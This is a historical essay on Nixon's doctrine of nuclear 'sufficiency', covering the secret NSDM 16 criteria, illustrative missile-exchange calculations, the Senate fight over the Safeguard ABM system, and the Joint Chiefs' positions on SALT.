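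The argument for it was political. If Soviet leaders expected to lose far fewer people than the United States, they might take greater risks in a crisis, and an American president might be the first to back down. Nixon had said something close to this on 13 June. But both countries would have lost tens of millions of people, and nobody could show how large the difference between their losses had to be before it affected a leader's decisions. Nixon sometimes seemed to share this doubt. When the council discussed the heavier payloads of Soviet missiles, he said, "Forget payload; enough is enough." Laird told him that payload would make a big difference in the long run.

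Government estimates suggest that the United States did not clearly meet this criterion when Nixon adopted it. The February briefing estimated that between 36 and 69 percent of Americans would die, compared with between 13 and 42 percent of the Soviet population. The Joint Chiefs of Staff history attributes this difference mainly to the greater explosive power that Soviet warheads could deliver and to Americans living closer together. The United States could build larger warheads, but no weapon could change how closely its people lived.

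Packard's May figures for the planned force support the same conclusion. If the Soviets struck first, 140 million Americans and about 90 million Soviets would die. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet figure was probably a cautious estimate of the deaths American forces could be sure of causing. Nixon never defined "significantly", but if 140 million was "significantly more" than 90 million, the United States needed either a larger force than it planned or better protection for its people. If it was not, the criterion allowed a very large Soviet advantage.

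### Defences against small attacks

NSDM 16 mostly left the choice of weapons open, but its fourth criterion required the government to "deploy defenses" that would keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches "to a low level". In practice this meant an ABM system covering the whole country, and Nixon had already proposed Safeguard in March. By asking for protection only against small attacks, he accepted his advisers' conclusion that defending the country against a full Soviet attack was impossible.

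China was the most likely source of a small attack. Packard had told the council in February that long-range Spartan interceptors would protect the country against an early, primitive Chinese force. He expected them to fail once China added penetration aids (decoys and other devices that help a warhead get past a defence).

To test the criterion, officials would have had to decide how large a "small" attack was and how much damage counted as "low". Suppose that ten warheads are on their way, the defenders fire two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success. If the failures are independent, each warhead has a 4 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one does is

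1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

The chance that at least one warhead gets through falls to about 8 percent with three interceptors per warhead, but rises to 71 percent with two interceptors per warhead and thirty warheads. Since one warhead could destroy much of a city, a planner could have used the same criterion to justify a modest system or one several times larger.

Smith's February objection to defending cities would also have applied to a larger system. A system that could stop thirty Chinese missiles could also stop thirty Soviet missiles that had survived an American first strike, so Soviet leaders might have built more missiles or planned to fire them sooner.

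The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites, which could not protect the whole United States. By signing it, Nixon gave up the right to build a national defence less than three years after ordering the government to plan for one.

### A worked example with 1,054 and 1,440 missiles

Suppose that the United States keeps the 1,054 ICBMs it had in 1968 while the Soviet force grows to 1,440. The United States would then have 386 fewer missiles than the Soviet Union, a gap of 27 percent. A politician could call this inferiority from these numbers alone, but an official applying NSDM 16 would need much more information.

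The table gives the expected results of a surprise attack on the American silos under three assumptions about Soviet weapons, calculated with the earlier method for a disarming strike. In the first two cases, the Soviet Union fires every missile, so 386 silos receive a second warhead. In the last, it fires two warheads at every silo and keeps its remaining missiles.

| Soviet weapons | American ICBMs left | Soviet ICBMs left |
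|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, 10 percent chance of destroying a silo | 914 | 0 |
| One warhead per missile, 80 percent chance | 149 | 0 |
| Three warheads per missile, 80 percent chance | 42 | 737 |

The missile totals are the same in every row, so an official can't use them to work out how much of the force would survive to retaliate. They do show that if the Soviets had fewer than 1,054 missiles, each with a single warhead, some American silos would escape however accurate the missiles were. With 1,440 Soviet missiles, the totals no longer guarantee this. The official would also have to count the bombers on alert and the submarines at sea, which would survive in all three cases.

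The incentive to strike first also depends on how many warheads each missile carries. With single warheads, the Soviet Union would use up 1,440 missiles to destroy 140 American ones in the first case and 905 in the second, a poor exchange in both cases. With three warheads per missile, it could destroy 1,012 by firing only 703. A first strike would then look more attractive to Soviet planners, although American submarines could still destroy Soviet cities. The council had worried about this in February, when members discussed whether large Soviet SS-9 missiles fitted with MIRVs could destroy 1,000 Minuteman silos.

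An official could easily misjudge relative damage from missile totals. In February 1969 the briefers expected the Soviet Union to come out "ahead or equal" in a nuclear exchange, although by the latest published count it still had fewer ICBMs than the United States. To compare the damage, an official would have to know the size of the warheads, how many would arrive, and where people and factories were.

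The totals don't measure the danger from small or accidental attacks. One Soviet missile launched by accident is equally dangerous whether the Soviet Union has 900 or 1,440, and a count of offensive missiles leaves out the interceptors that might stop it.

The United States could therefore meet all four criteria with 386 fewer missiles than the Soviet Union, or fail some of them with more. Nixon's criteria were a much better guide to whether the country was safe than his campaign figures, but a weaker reply to anyone who pointed out that the Soviet Union had 1,440 missiles and the United States had 1,054.

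### "Diplomatic sufficiency" and the review of 1973

Officials were still arguing about the criteria more than two years later. In a December 1971 interagency paper, they found "serious questions of interpretation" and doubted that the damage criterion affected planning at all. They also asked whether the United States needed a separate standard of "diplomatic sufficiency", because forces that met the criteria could still be smaller in number than the Soviet Union's.

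The idea had some merit. Allied governments could see the missile totals but not the secret calculations of how many warheads would survive an attack. If those numbers weakened allies' confidence or emboldened Soviet leaders, the harm would be real even if the totals meant little militarily.

But diplomatic sufficiency would have tied American forces to Soviet numbers again. If the Soviet Union built 200 missiles of no military value, the United States might have had to match them for appearances. Planners would also have had to guess which numbers impressed foreign governments, and those could change whenever Moscow advertised a different one. The alternative was to persuade allies and voters that the totals were a poor measure, but the administration could not do that with a secret directive.

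Concern about appearances affected American programmes in any case. The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* gives the findings of a 1973 review of nuclear policy. Among the main influences on the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine, the group listed a feeling that the United States had to match the pace of Soviet weapons development for political reasons, although nothing in NSDM 16 required this.

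The group found that NSDM 16 was still the only formal presidential guidance on nuclear policy apart from the directives for SALT. Its members described the criteria as "vague and subject to varying interpretations" and considered the one on national missile defence meaningless after the ABM Treaty. The criteria also gave no guidance on how to use nuclear weapons in a war, or on what shorter-range weapons to buy and station in Europe and Asia. This last criticism was a little unfair, because Nixon had limited NSDM 16 to attacks on the United States. But he had also described it as provisional, and in four years he had not replaced it with anything more complete.

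The working group also saw a risk in objectives that were too general. Planners could not derive a list of weapons from them, so advocates could claim that almost any programme was necessary. The group was worried about the policy it was proposing, but NSDM 16 had the same problem. An admiral who wanted more submarines and a general who wanted better missile defences could both have cited that memorandum.

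The lack of numbers may be one reason the criteria lasted. If Nixon had set a required number of surviving warheads or a maximum ratio of American to Soviet deaths, each new intelligence estimate could have shown that he was not meeting his own standard. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, Donald Rumsfeld sent the White House a defence review that still listed NSDM 16 under current policy on strategic nuclear forces. Rumsfeld took over the Defense Department in November 1975, more than six years after Nixon issued the criteria "pending further studies".

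## Explaining the change in public

Nixon used the word "sufficiency" in public five months before he approved a definition of it. At his first press conference as President, on 27 January 1969, a reporter reminded him that he and Laird had both stressed the need for superiority over the Soviet Union. The reporter asked what superiority could mean when each side could already destroy the other, and how it differed from the "sufficiency" that Kissinger favoured.

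In *The President's News Conference*, Nixon (1969) began by playing down the difference between sufficiency and superiority. He said Kissinger's sufficiency "would meet, certainly, my guideline" with regard to superiority, and he thought it would meet Laird's too. He then rejected the word "parity". He argued that parity did not guarantee peace, because wars usually occur "when each side believes it has a chance to win". He also rejected "superiority", because it might put the other side in an inferior position and give "great impetus to its own arms race". He wanted enough military power to defend American interests and keep the country's commitments abroad, and he thought "sufficiency" was the best term for that.

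Nixon's argument against parity was weak. Two armies of equal size may each hope to win, but two countries that can both retaliate after a nuclear attack have little reason to. His argument against superiority was better, and the May study of Soviet reactions later supported it. It was also surprising coming from him, because three months earlier he had warned radio listeners about a "security gap".

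Nixon was due at the Pentagon that afternoon for his first major military briefing, and the National Security Council would not discuss the strategic balance until mid-February. Later in the press conference he told reporters that foreign policy should not be made by "off-the-cuff responses in press conferences", although he had just come close to doing that. The word "sufficiency" suited a President who did not yet know what his policy would be, because he could also have applied it to a large build-up if the review had recommended one.

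### Superiority, parity or sufficiency

American conservatives expected the word "superiority." Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013) that presidents and congressional leaders had until then supported superiority. The Kennedy administration even won Senate support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty by arguing that it would reinforce the American lead. Senator Richard Russell, a Georgia Democrat with great influence over military spending, said that if the world had to begin again with a new Adam and Eve, he wanted them to be American.

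Laird had to consider his own record, since in a 1962 book he had called for the United States to increase its superiority and be able to win a nuclear war. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian strategist, recalled the passage in a paper for *The Super-Powers*, an Institute for Strategic Studies conference held in The Hague in September 1969.

Superiority would have signalled to Moscow that the United States meant to stay ahead however much the Soviet Union built. Nixon thought this would speed up the arms race, but Holst mentioned some evidence to the contrary from the naval races of the nineteenth century. Britain had shown that it would keep a fixed margin over its rivals, which may have discouraged them from trying to catch up. The comparison was of little use to the United States in 1969, because the Soviet Union had already caught up in the way that mattered, by protecting its missiles.

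Allies might have liked to hear that the United States was still ahead, but they could see that its lead was shrinking. Holst noted the further argument that a commanding American position showed countries without nuclear weapons how far they would have to go to join the leading powers. He also thought it arguable that those countries would want nuclear weapons less if the superpowers relied on them less.

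"Parity" would have described the strategic balance more accurately. Using the word would have recognized Soviet leaders as equals, a useful start to arms talks, but it might also have encouraged the boldness that State Department analysts had feared in 1967. It would also have confirmed allies' doubts about extended deterrence. At home, Nixon could hardly adopt a word that his party's platform had used as an accusation. The public might also have taken parity to mean equal numbers, and then every new Soviet missile would have seemed to require an American one.

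By choosing the word "sufficiency," Nixon avoided comparing American forces with Soviet ones. He could tell Moscow that the United States did not insist on being ahead, without saying where it would stop building. He could tell allies that he would have the forces to keep his commitments to them. He did not have to admit to conservatives that the Soviet Union had caught up, and he had assured them that sufficiency met his earlier guideline on superiority.

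Krepon sees the choice of "sufficiency" as a way to mollify hawks while negotiating with the Kremlin, which would never have accepted American superiority as a basis for agreement. The word did serve that purpose. But Nixon adopted it while he was still delaying a date for the talks, so the talks are at best part of the explanation.

### Packard's remark and the experts' reactions

Packard, who had led the review of American nuclear strategy, made the best-known comment on the word "sufficiency". When asked what the President meant by it, he said it was "a good word to use in a speech" and that beyond that "it doesn't mean a God-damned thing".

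The quotation can be traced to Lang (1969), a letter from Serge Lang of the University of California, Berkeley, in the New York Review of Books of 21 August. Lang cited a Washington Post dispatch on the front page of the International Herald Tribune for 18 June, and said that major American newspapers did not seem to have printed it. Packard later told an interviewer for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he remembered calling sufficiency "a good expression to use in a speech" and adding that he didn't really know what it meant. There is therefore little doubt that he said something similar, but the stronger wording depends on the dispatch that Lang copied.

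Packard's remark is more understandable given its date. On 18 June the council was still discussing the four criteria, and Nixon did not approve them for another six days, so the word Packard was describing had no official definition. In the WGBH interview he said that superiority had also been very hard to define in a nuclear world, and that officials had "got down to the word sufficiency" after struggling with it.

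The journalist I. F. Stone similarly wrote in The New York Review of Books that sufficiency and superiority were hard to tell apart in practice. He pointed out that Kennedy had called for arms "sufficient beyond doubt" in his 1961 inaugural address, at the start of a build-up. Eisenhower's officials had used the same idea to oppose buying more weapons, so both sides of the argument had already used the word.

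In Europe, a writer for the Dutch-language journal Streven thought sufficiency seemed an improvement on Nixon's campaign talk of superiority, but immediately asked what it was. He suspected that the administration was using a clever tactic across its defence policy, trimming the most extreme demands to weaken the opposition while still investing in Vietnam, missile defence and more missiles.

Specialists were mostly critical of the alternatives to sufficiency. Albert Wohlstetter, who had helped create the theory of second-strike forces, reviewed a draft Brookings Institution essay on military policy in RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* (1968). He wrote that superiority, like parity, was "too vague to give much of a shape to anything", and advised against answering one with the other. He wanted the essay to establish what specific American objectives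 required instead of matching totals of missiles and megatons. This was close to a case for sufficiency, provided that somebody stated the objectives. Wohlstetter also complained that the essay concentrated on the two superpowers and neglected the protection of allies, who might want their own nuclear weapons if the American commitment weakened.

Holst made the fullest attempt to compare superiority, parity and sufficiency in his paper for the Institute for Strategic Studies. He asked how much more of which weapons a country would need to be superior, how anyone could compare forces built on different plans, and when a lead affected political or military events. Parity raised many of the same questions because it was also a comparison. Sufficiency depended on Soviet forces less directly, and at first it looked like an absolute standard. But an American planner who wanted to be sure of destroying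 a given share of Soviet industry would need more warheads if the Soviet Union built missile defences or learned to destroy American silos.

Holst thought McNamara's assured destruction standard had helped officials resist demands for more offensive weapons. McNamara had published his percentages, so an official could say that American forces already met them. But if Soviet defences improved, the United States would need more missiles to meet the same percentages. Holst suggested instead requiring that the United States be able to do at least as much damage to the Soviet Union as it suffered itself. Nixon had adopted a looser version of this idea three months earlier in the damage criterion of the secret NSDM 16.

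The conference's members included Georgi Arbatov, the director of Moscow's institute for American studies, and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Nixon's National Security Council staff. According to Arms Control Wonk, Sonnenfeldt co-wrote the memorandum that set out the four criteria for Kissinger in June. He could have told Holst what the administration meant by sufficiency, if he had been free to.

### The annual reports of 1970, 1971 and 1972

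In February 1970 Nixon sent Congress a 40,000-word foreign policy report, which he called the first of its kind by a President (Nixon, 1970). He had Packard at the press briefing to answer questions about defence. In *Report to the Congress on U.S. Foreign Policy by President Nixon*, Nixon wrote that the council had considered weapons programmes and its position for the arms talks "in the light of new criteria of strategic sufficiency". The public thus learned that there was now a standard, but the directive that contained it remained secret.

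Nixon's advisers discussed the second report in February 1971. The minutes published by the Office of the Historian show that Kissinger wanted to explain the administration's view of the world to the public, the bureaucracy and foreign governments, and to raise the level of debate above "newspaper nit-picking". Laird wanted more emphasis on "realistic deterrence", a phrase he hoped to sell to Congress and the public. He also wanted to "fudge" a passage about who had suggested banning missile defences. Nixon complained of the country's "pathetic idealism on arms control" and said that "cosmetics" greatly affected how people saw the subject, whatever the substance.

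Nobody in these minutes discussed how to define sufficiency, and Nixon said he had not yet read the final draft. But the *Second Annual Report to the Congress on United States Foreign Policy* (Nixon, 1971), published on 25 February, gave the word two meanings.

The definitions are in a section called *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. In its "narrow military sense", sufficiency meant enough force to inflict damage "sufficient to deter" an attacker. This was a little circular, but it corresponded to the second-strike requirement in NSDM 16. The "broader political sense" was enough force to prevent others from coercing the United States and its allies.

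A country could pass the military test and still fail the political one. Suppose the Soviet Union could destroy most American missile silos during a crisis over West Berlin while sparing American cities. American submarines could still destroy Soviet cities in reply, but the Soviet Union would then destroy American cities. A president with no other option might give way over Berlin, even though his forces could inflict all the damage assured destruction required. Nixon wrote that neither he nor his successors should be limited to the mass destruction of civilians, and that planning forces solely around a theoretical number of enemy deaths would be wrong. He had made much the same complaint about the four criteria in June 1969.

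The public definition differed from the secret one in other ways. Nixon included allies, whom NSDM 16 had left out. He also said American forces should not look to a reasonable Soviet observer like preparations for a disarming attack, and argued that American MIRVs were too few, too inaccurate and too small to threaten Soviet silos. The section does not mention relative deaths and industrial damage, or defending the country against small attacks.

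Nixon then gave Congress the argument that Packard's figures had supported in private. He said both countries had reached a point where "small numerical advantages in strategic forces have little military relevance". He added that trying for a large advantage would only start a pointless arms race.

The missile totals of the time fitted this argument fairly well. Time's *Nixon's World* gave the Soviet Union 1,440 ICBMs and 350 submarine missiles, against 1,054 and 656 for the United States. The Soviet total of 1,790 was less than 5 percent above the American total of 1,710, and the United States had a larger bomber force. But Time also reported that the Soviet Union was expected to catch up in submarine missiles within three years, which would increase its lead in total missiles to 23 percent if nothing else changed. Nixon did not say whether that would still be small. He warned Moscow that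 he would respond to "major" improvements that threatened the balance, and in another part of the report, *The strategic balance*, he wrote that the past year had not shown whether Soviet leaders wanted more than the ability to retaliate.

Time magazine described sufficiency as a condition that both powers had reached, in which neither was clearly superior and each could devastate the other. This was almost exactly a description of parity, a word Nixon had avoided for two years.

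The third report came out on 9 February 1972, shortly before Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow. In the accompanying message, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he said it would help Americans understand his broad purposes before the trips. The report had grown to 95,000 words, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Nixon's message*, and the published highlights began with China and the Soviet Union. Strategic policy and forces take up about five pages and arms control about nine, according to the contents list of *Third Annual Report to the Congress on United States Foreign Policy* (Nixon, 1972). After announcing a standard in 1970 and explaining it in 1971, Nixon presented American nuclear forces in 1972 as one part of a larger diplomatic programme.

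### The gain and the cost of a vague word

The vagueness of "sufficiency" helped Nixon most in 1969. Laird could support missile defence and new warheads as necessary for sufficiency, and Smith could support limits on both because a sufficient force needed nothing more. Neither had to win the argument over numbers before the government could prepare for talks. If Nixon had announced parity in January, he would have had to defend the word to conservatives before he had any study to support it, and if he had announced superiority, he would have needed a programme to achieve it.

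By 1971 Nixon had less reason to be vague, since he could draw on his advisers' studies and the talks were under way. McNamara had shown, by publishing his percentages, that a government could give the public a measurable standard without revealing its war plans. Nixon reasonably objected to relying on those percentages alone, but he did not replace them with anything Congress could check. His political definition made checking harder, because whether a country feels coerced depends partly on what its leaders and their opponents think of the balance. A critic who believed that a Soviet lead in missiles would embolden Moscow could quote Nixon's own report to argue for closing it.

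Krepon concludes that sufficiency did not prevent new weapons and that both supporters and critics of the arms agreements were unhappy with the administration. James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, asked for "essential equivalence" between American and Soviet forces, in a report excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces*. Under pressure from the Pentagon and members of Congress, Nixon himself insisted in the next round of arms talks on roughly equal numbers for both countries (according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*), a standard that any senator could check by counting.

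## Resistance from the military, Congress and outside critics

Nixon's opponents wanted different things, so a concession to one group usually gave another a reason to complain. The Joint Chiefs wanted the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union, liberal senators wanted it to stop adding weapons, and conservatives outside the administration wanted at least as many missiles as Moscow had.

### The Joint Chiefs' case for superiority

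In December 1968, a month before Nixon took office, the Joint Chiefs circulated a statement of the strategy they thought the country needed. Its nuclear objectives included "maintaining continued strategic superiority", limiting damage to the United States and its allies, and ending any war with a "relative advantage" (Poole 2013, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1969–1972*). The Chiefs therefore wanted a heavy missile defence against the Soviet Union, which McNamara had refused to build and which Packard thought Moscow could defeat cheaply.

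The Joint Chiefs had serious reasons for their resistance. In March 1969 they complained that the Defense Department's first study of nuclear strategies judged every option by assured destruction and measured a war only by its deaths. Later that spring they said civilian analysts were treating Soviet leaders as a "mirror image" of American ones, content with deterrence and equality. The Chiefs thought deterrence and equality were only Moscow's minimum aims and believed it was trying to gain relative power. If they were right, the Soviet Union would keep building weapons regardless of what the United States did, so the risk of provoking it was a weaker reason for restraint.

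In June officials considered three plans for buying weapons. The most ambitious would have prepared for Soviet forces well above the highest intelligence projections. A middle plan would have changed the existing programme as little as possible, and the most cautious would have held back new weapons to help the arms talks. Laird chose the middle plan because he thought a larger programme would make Moscow doubt American motives and cost more than Congress would accept. The Chiefs chose the ambitious plan. They attributed past stability to "a decidedly superior force" and argued that economic pressure might make Soviet leaders accept inferiority. That was possible, but the Soviet Union had built up its forces rapidly since 1962 and did not look close to its limit.

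Laird's view prevailed. In the next budget, most of the Chiefs wanted full-scale development of a new bomber (later the B-1), an advanced land-based missile, and Trident, a submarine whose missiles would have a longer range than Poseidon. Laird approved engineering work on the bomber, design studies for Trident, and $6 million for the missile. This continued all three projects without a promise to deploy any of them.

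The Chiefs continued their campaign even after NSDM 16. They proposed Unger's rejected condition again in December 1969 and June 1970, and were still pressing Laird for a "relative advantage" in 1971. They had one small success in June 1971, when Laird issued guidance that accepted war plans designed to limit damage but ruled out buying new forces for the purpose. Wheeler, who had retired in July 1970, told a colleague early that year that he was leaving with the country's defence "reduced to the danger point".

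The Chiefs' resistance did little to disrupt the policy, partly because superiority and sufficiency required almost the same weapons for the first few years. For mid-1971, the Chiefs' plan differed from President Johnson's only in keeping 420 B-52 bombers instead of 285. Packard told Kissinger's Review Group in May 1969 that the Chiefs and the Defense Department had no real problems over strategic forces and that the main disputes were about conventional forces.

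The Chiefs also disagreed about what to buy, and each man's idea of superiority relied heavily on his own service. By January 1971 General William Westmoreland of the Army wanted 16 Safeguard sites instead of 12 and a three-year delay to the B-1 bomber. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt of the Navy doubted that the country still needed land-based missiles, bombers and submarines that could each do the whole job alone, and he wanted more Trident submarines sooner. General John Ryan of the Air Force wanted 250 more Minuteman IIIs and no early decision on Trident.

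In September 1970, with a large deficit expected, Nixon ordered "no visible reductions" in strategic programmes until the arms talks reached a result. He took about $3 billion from conventional forces instead. He still allowed savings on air defences and bomber operating costs, which foreign governments were less likely to notice.

### Laird's warnings about the SS-9

Laird tried to persuade Congress that the Soviet threat was growing. In March 1969 he told senators there was no question that the Soviet Union was seeking a first-strike capability. His main evidence was the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile.

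The intelligence was less certain. According to Poole, analysts estimated in June that the Soviet Union had 258 SS-9 launchers in service or under construction. They thought the missile had the range, accuracy and explosive power to attack Minuteman silos, but the Soviets had tested it only with three warheads that could not steer to separate targets. An officer on the Joint Staff told Wheeler that the estimate supported "a grim view" of Soviet growth, though not unanimously.

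Suppose Laird was right about where the programme was heading, and each warhead could be aimed separately with an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. The 258 missiles would carry 774 warheads and destroy about 619 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That would have been a serious loss, but the United States would still have had 381 Minutemen, its submarines at sea and any bombers that took off in time. Laird therefore had good grounds for worrying about the silos, but much weaker grounds for saying that Moscow would soon be able to strike first and escape retaliation.

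A Senate investigation later found that Defense Secretary Laird's public position had affected intelligence. In September 1969, CIA director Richard Helms removed a paragraph from an estimate after one of Laird's assistants pointed out that it contradicted the Secretary. The paragraph had called a Soviet attempt at a first-strike capability highly unlikely. The State Department's analysts restored the judgement in a footnote.

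Laird's warnings helped the administration argue for missile defence but made sufficiency harder to justify. If the Soviet Union was close to a first-strike capability, voters had little reason to believe that small differences in missile numbers didn't matter.

### The fight over Safeguard

Nixon inherited the Sentinel missile defence programme from Johnson and ordered a review of it in February 1969. Sentinel was meant to protect American cities against a small Chinese attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Sentinel Program Review* supported a revised version that would "add essential protection of our second strike capability".

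Packard presented a similar plan to the National Security Council on 5 March. He wanted to defend Minuteman silos, bomber bases and the national command in Washington. According to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, Nixon asked why the United States shouldn't just build more offensive weapons. Packard answered that this would be more provocative and encourage the arms race.

Vice President Spiro Agnew was the most sceptical person in the room. He asked what good the system would do if the Soviets could still damage American cities, and whether submarines and bombers were enough on their own. "Polaris can't destroy their missiles," Laird replied. The administration planned to present Safeguard as a way to protect its ability to retaliate, but Laird seems to have valued Minuteman partly because it could attack Soviet missiles, a role that sufficiency did not require.

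Wheeler thought the plan's supporters were neglecting China. He said a few Chinese missiles might stop the United States from defending Taiwan, which he called "reverse deterrence". Gerard Smith was due to testify to Congress the next day, and Nixon suggested selling the plan by leaving a "thick" defence of the whole country "hanging out there a bit" before settling for less. Smith was free to say he strongly opposed it.

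According to Poole, the White House polled senators and concluded that Packard's plan would lose. Nixon announced it anyway on 14 March under the name Safeguard. He and Kissinger thought an ABM programme could become Moscow's main incentive to agree to arms limits, and Nixon also worried about an irrational Chinese attack. Poole puts the number of planned sites at 12, while Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* puts it at 14, including sites in Alaska and Hawaii.

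Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, and John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, led the opposition in the Senate. They wanted to continue research but forbid deployment. Their allies argued that Safeguard would not work, would cost several times the official estimate and would endanger the arms talks. Senator Edmund Muskie said in the Congressional Record that scientists might eventually develop a credible system, but that deploying one too early would bring "costs and consequences we will regret".

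The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by 10 votes to 7. University of Toronto's *30 June 1969* summarises a report from Canada's ambassador in Washington, who said that the losing side would file a minority report. Most commentators could not remember this happening before with a major defence system. The ambassador expected a vote of perhaps 51 to 49 in the full Senate.

The list below gives the roll calls that followed, starting with Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 53*. Each was on an amendment to restrict the programme, so the administration needed the amendment to fail.

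| Amendment | Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: no money for Safeguard or its components | 6 August 1969 | 11 | 89 |
| Smith, revised: no money for Safeguard, but research on other systems | 6 August 1969 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooper–Hart: research but no deployment | 6 August 1969 | 49 | 51 |
| McIntyre: programme continues, but no operational missiles | 7 August 1969 | 27 | 70 |
| Cooper: no money for additional sites | 12 August 1970 | 47 | 52 |

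Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, would not vote for any spending on Safeguard, even on research. After her first amendment failed, Cooper and Hart's side persuaded her to offer a second that all the system's opponents could support. The Senate split 50 to 50, which, as Time pointed out, was enough to defeat it. Agnew's vote against it made the result 50 to 51. Cooper and Hart's own amendment received one fewer vote in favor, probably because Smith opposed the research money it allowed.

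The administration got money to begin two sites, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, but liberals had come within one vote of stopping a major weapons programme. The two sites would defend missile silos, and Packard had told the council that Safeguard would have no capability against China unless it covered the whole country. The sites Congress funded therefore did little to satisfy the fourth criterion in NSDM 16.

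Nixon asked for more Safeguard sites in 1970, and Kissinger told Packard that the President wanted them "if only for bargaining effect". After Cooper's amendment failed that August, H. R. Haldeman wrote in his diary, published by the Nixon Library (1970), that the result was "better than we had expected". Nixon spent much of the day telephoning senators, including Henry Jackson, a Washington State Democrat who supported Safeguard. Nixon needed the support of Democrats like Jackson, who later took advantage of that need.

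### Why sufficiency did not satisfy the doves

*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80* (Pry and Hostyn, 2010) argues that Nixon chose the word "sufficiency" to placate Congress. It cites Kissinger's recollection that Nixon and his advisers decided before the inauguration that they could not "bulldoze" their defence programme through. Krepon thought the word was meant to mollify hawks, and it was vague enough to serve both purposes. Pry and Hostyn also treat Congress as the main obstacle to restoring superiority, but this is hard to reconcile with Packard's technical objections in February 1969.

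The doves remained dissatisfied. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, warned a Senate subcommittee in 1970 that "zealous men" could use a doctrine of sufficiency to support their favourite weapons. Newspapers had by then reported versions of the four secret criteria, with names such as "hostage equality" and "third country protection". Bundy said that the criteria could become "protective umbrellas for unchecked strategic expansionism".

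Officials could defend Safeguard as protection for the second strike, as a shield against China or as insurance against accidents, and could switch reasons whenever one came under attack. Sentinel and Safeguard used much of the same equipment, so opponents had reason to suspect that the government had chosen the system first and the purpose afterwards. They also feared that a limited system would grow. Packard told the council that Safeguard would not provide a rational base for a thick system, but the Chiefs still wanted one and proposed heavy defences again in February 1970, citing Army studies in which 28 sites would limit American deaths to 15.4 million.

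Nixon had said that American and Soviet security depended on mutual deterrence. Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, argued that any weapon that threatened either side's ability to retaliate would therefore make both less safe, and he proposed a freeze on MIRV testing. The Senate passed his nonbinding resolution by 72 to 6 in April 1970, but the Air Force began deploying MIRVs two months later.

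The administration could reply that defending silos was less threatening than adding missiles, and that it needed something to trade at the talks. The ABM Treaty of 1972 gave the bargaining argument some support. That September the new Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kenneth Rush, called the system a "catalyst" for the arms agreements, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. But Rush had an interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether Moscow would have accepted a treaty if the United States had only continued research.

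### What the Chiefs wanted in return for SALT

The Joint Chiefs never opposed arms limits outright. *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military 1969–1973* (Hunt 2016) reprints a memorandum of 17 June 1969 in which their chairman, Earle Wheeler, accepted three of the government's four basic options as possible starting points. He rejected the fourth because it would have banned MIRVs. He also wanted on-site inspection where national intelligence could not verify compliance, a six-year limit on any treaty and a right to withdraw. He wanted an active programme of "safeguards" to accompany the treaty and keep American security from deteriorating.

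By November 1971 the Chiefs were more worried. Admiral Thomas Moorer, who had replaced Wheeler as chairman, told Laird that Soviet missile forces had moved "past the parity that once would have made a freeze militarily sound". The administration's proposed freeze would have left the Soviet Union with about 600 more missiles than the United States. Moorer instead wanted a ceiling of 2,375 for both countries, with no more than 313 heavy missiles each. He feared the United States would otherwise be "locked into a position of inferiority".

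Equal ceilings would have allowed the United States to add 665 missiles, more than its entire submarine-launched force, to the 1,710 it had. Moorer acknowledged that the country might never build them, but he wanted the right to equality, partly because he thought Moscow would have little reason to concede it once the United States had accepted less.

Nixon signed an unequal agreement against the Chiefs' main demand. The five-year Interim Agreement of May 1972 allowed the Soviet Union about 2,360 land-based and submarine missiles and the United States 1,710. It left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead, and did not restrict MIRVs.

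On 2 June, a week after the signing, Moorer sent Laird a list of assurances that the Chiefs wanted alongside the agreement. They asked for better intelligence on Soviet compliance, aggressive modernisation and research, and preparations to expand American forces quickly if the agreement collapsed. They wanted full support for the B-1 and Trident, and faster work on a submarine-launched cruise missile. They also opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. Without these assurances, they thought, further limits on offensive weapons would endanger American security.

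The Chiefs did have a military reason to support the agreement, because they expected the gap between American and Soviet forces in 1977 to be smaller with it than without it. They also worried about the reaction at home, and Moorer warned that a public celebration of arms control could weaken the country's willingness to pay for defence. He hoped a strong list of assurances would help in Congress.

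That month Laird publicly told Congress that he could not support the agreements unless it also funded new strategic weapons. Liberals found it odd to celebrate an arms limitation agreement by buying more arms, but few wanted to vote against the agreement itself. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August by 88 votes to 2. The two opponents, James Buckley and James Allen, thought it immoral to give up a way of protecting the population.

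The Chiefs asked for less in return for supporting the agreement than it seemed, because they had been requesting the bomber and Trident since early 1969. The agreement mainly gave them a new argument for those weapons. Their main new request was the submarine cruise missile. By supporting these programmes, Nixon kept the military's support for an agreement it considered unequal, but he also made it harder to claim that sufficiency would restrain the arms race.

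### Jackson's amendment

Senator Jackson accepted the ABM Treaty but disliked the Interim Agreement. He spent more than a month questioning American negotiators in the Armed Services Committee, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*, a sympathetic article in a conservative magazine. The article objected that the Soviet Union could replace its 313 SS-9s with a new missile carrying nearly twice the payload.

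Nixon had made himself vulnerable to such complaints. In his February 1972 foreign policy report, he wrote that Moscow could not be allowed "a significant numerical advantage" in overall strategic forces. In May he agreed to let it have 38 percent more missiles than the United States. He could answer that "overall" included bombers and warheads, but the missile totals were easier for a senator to explain.

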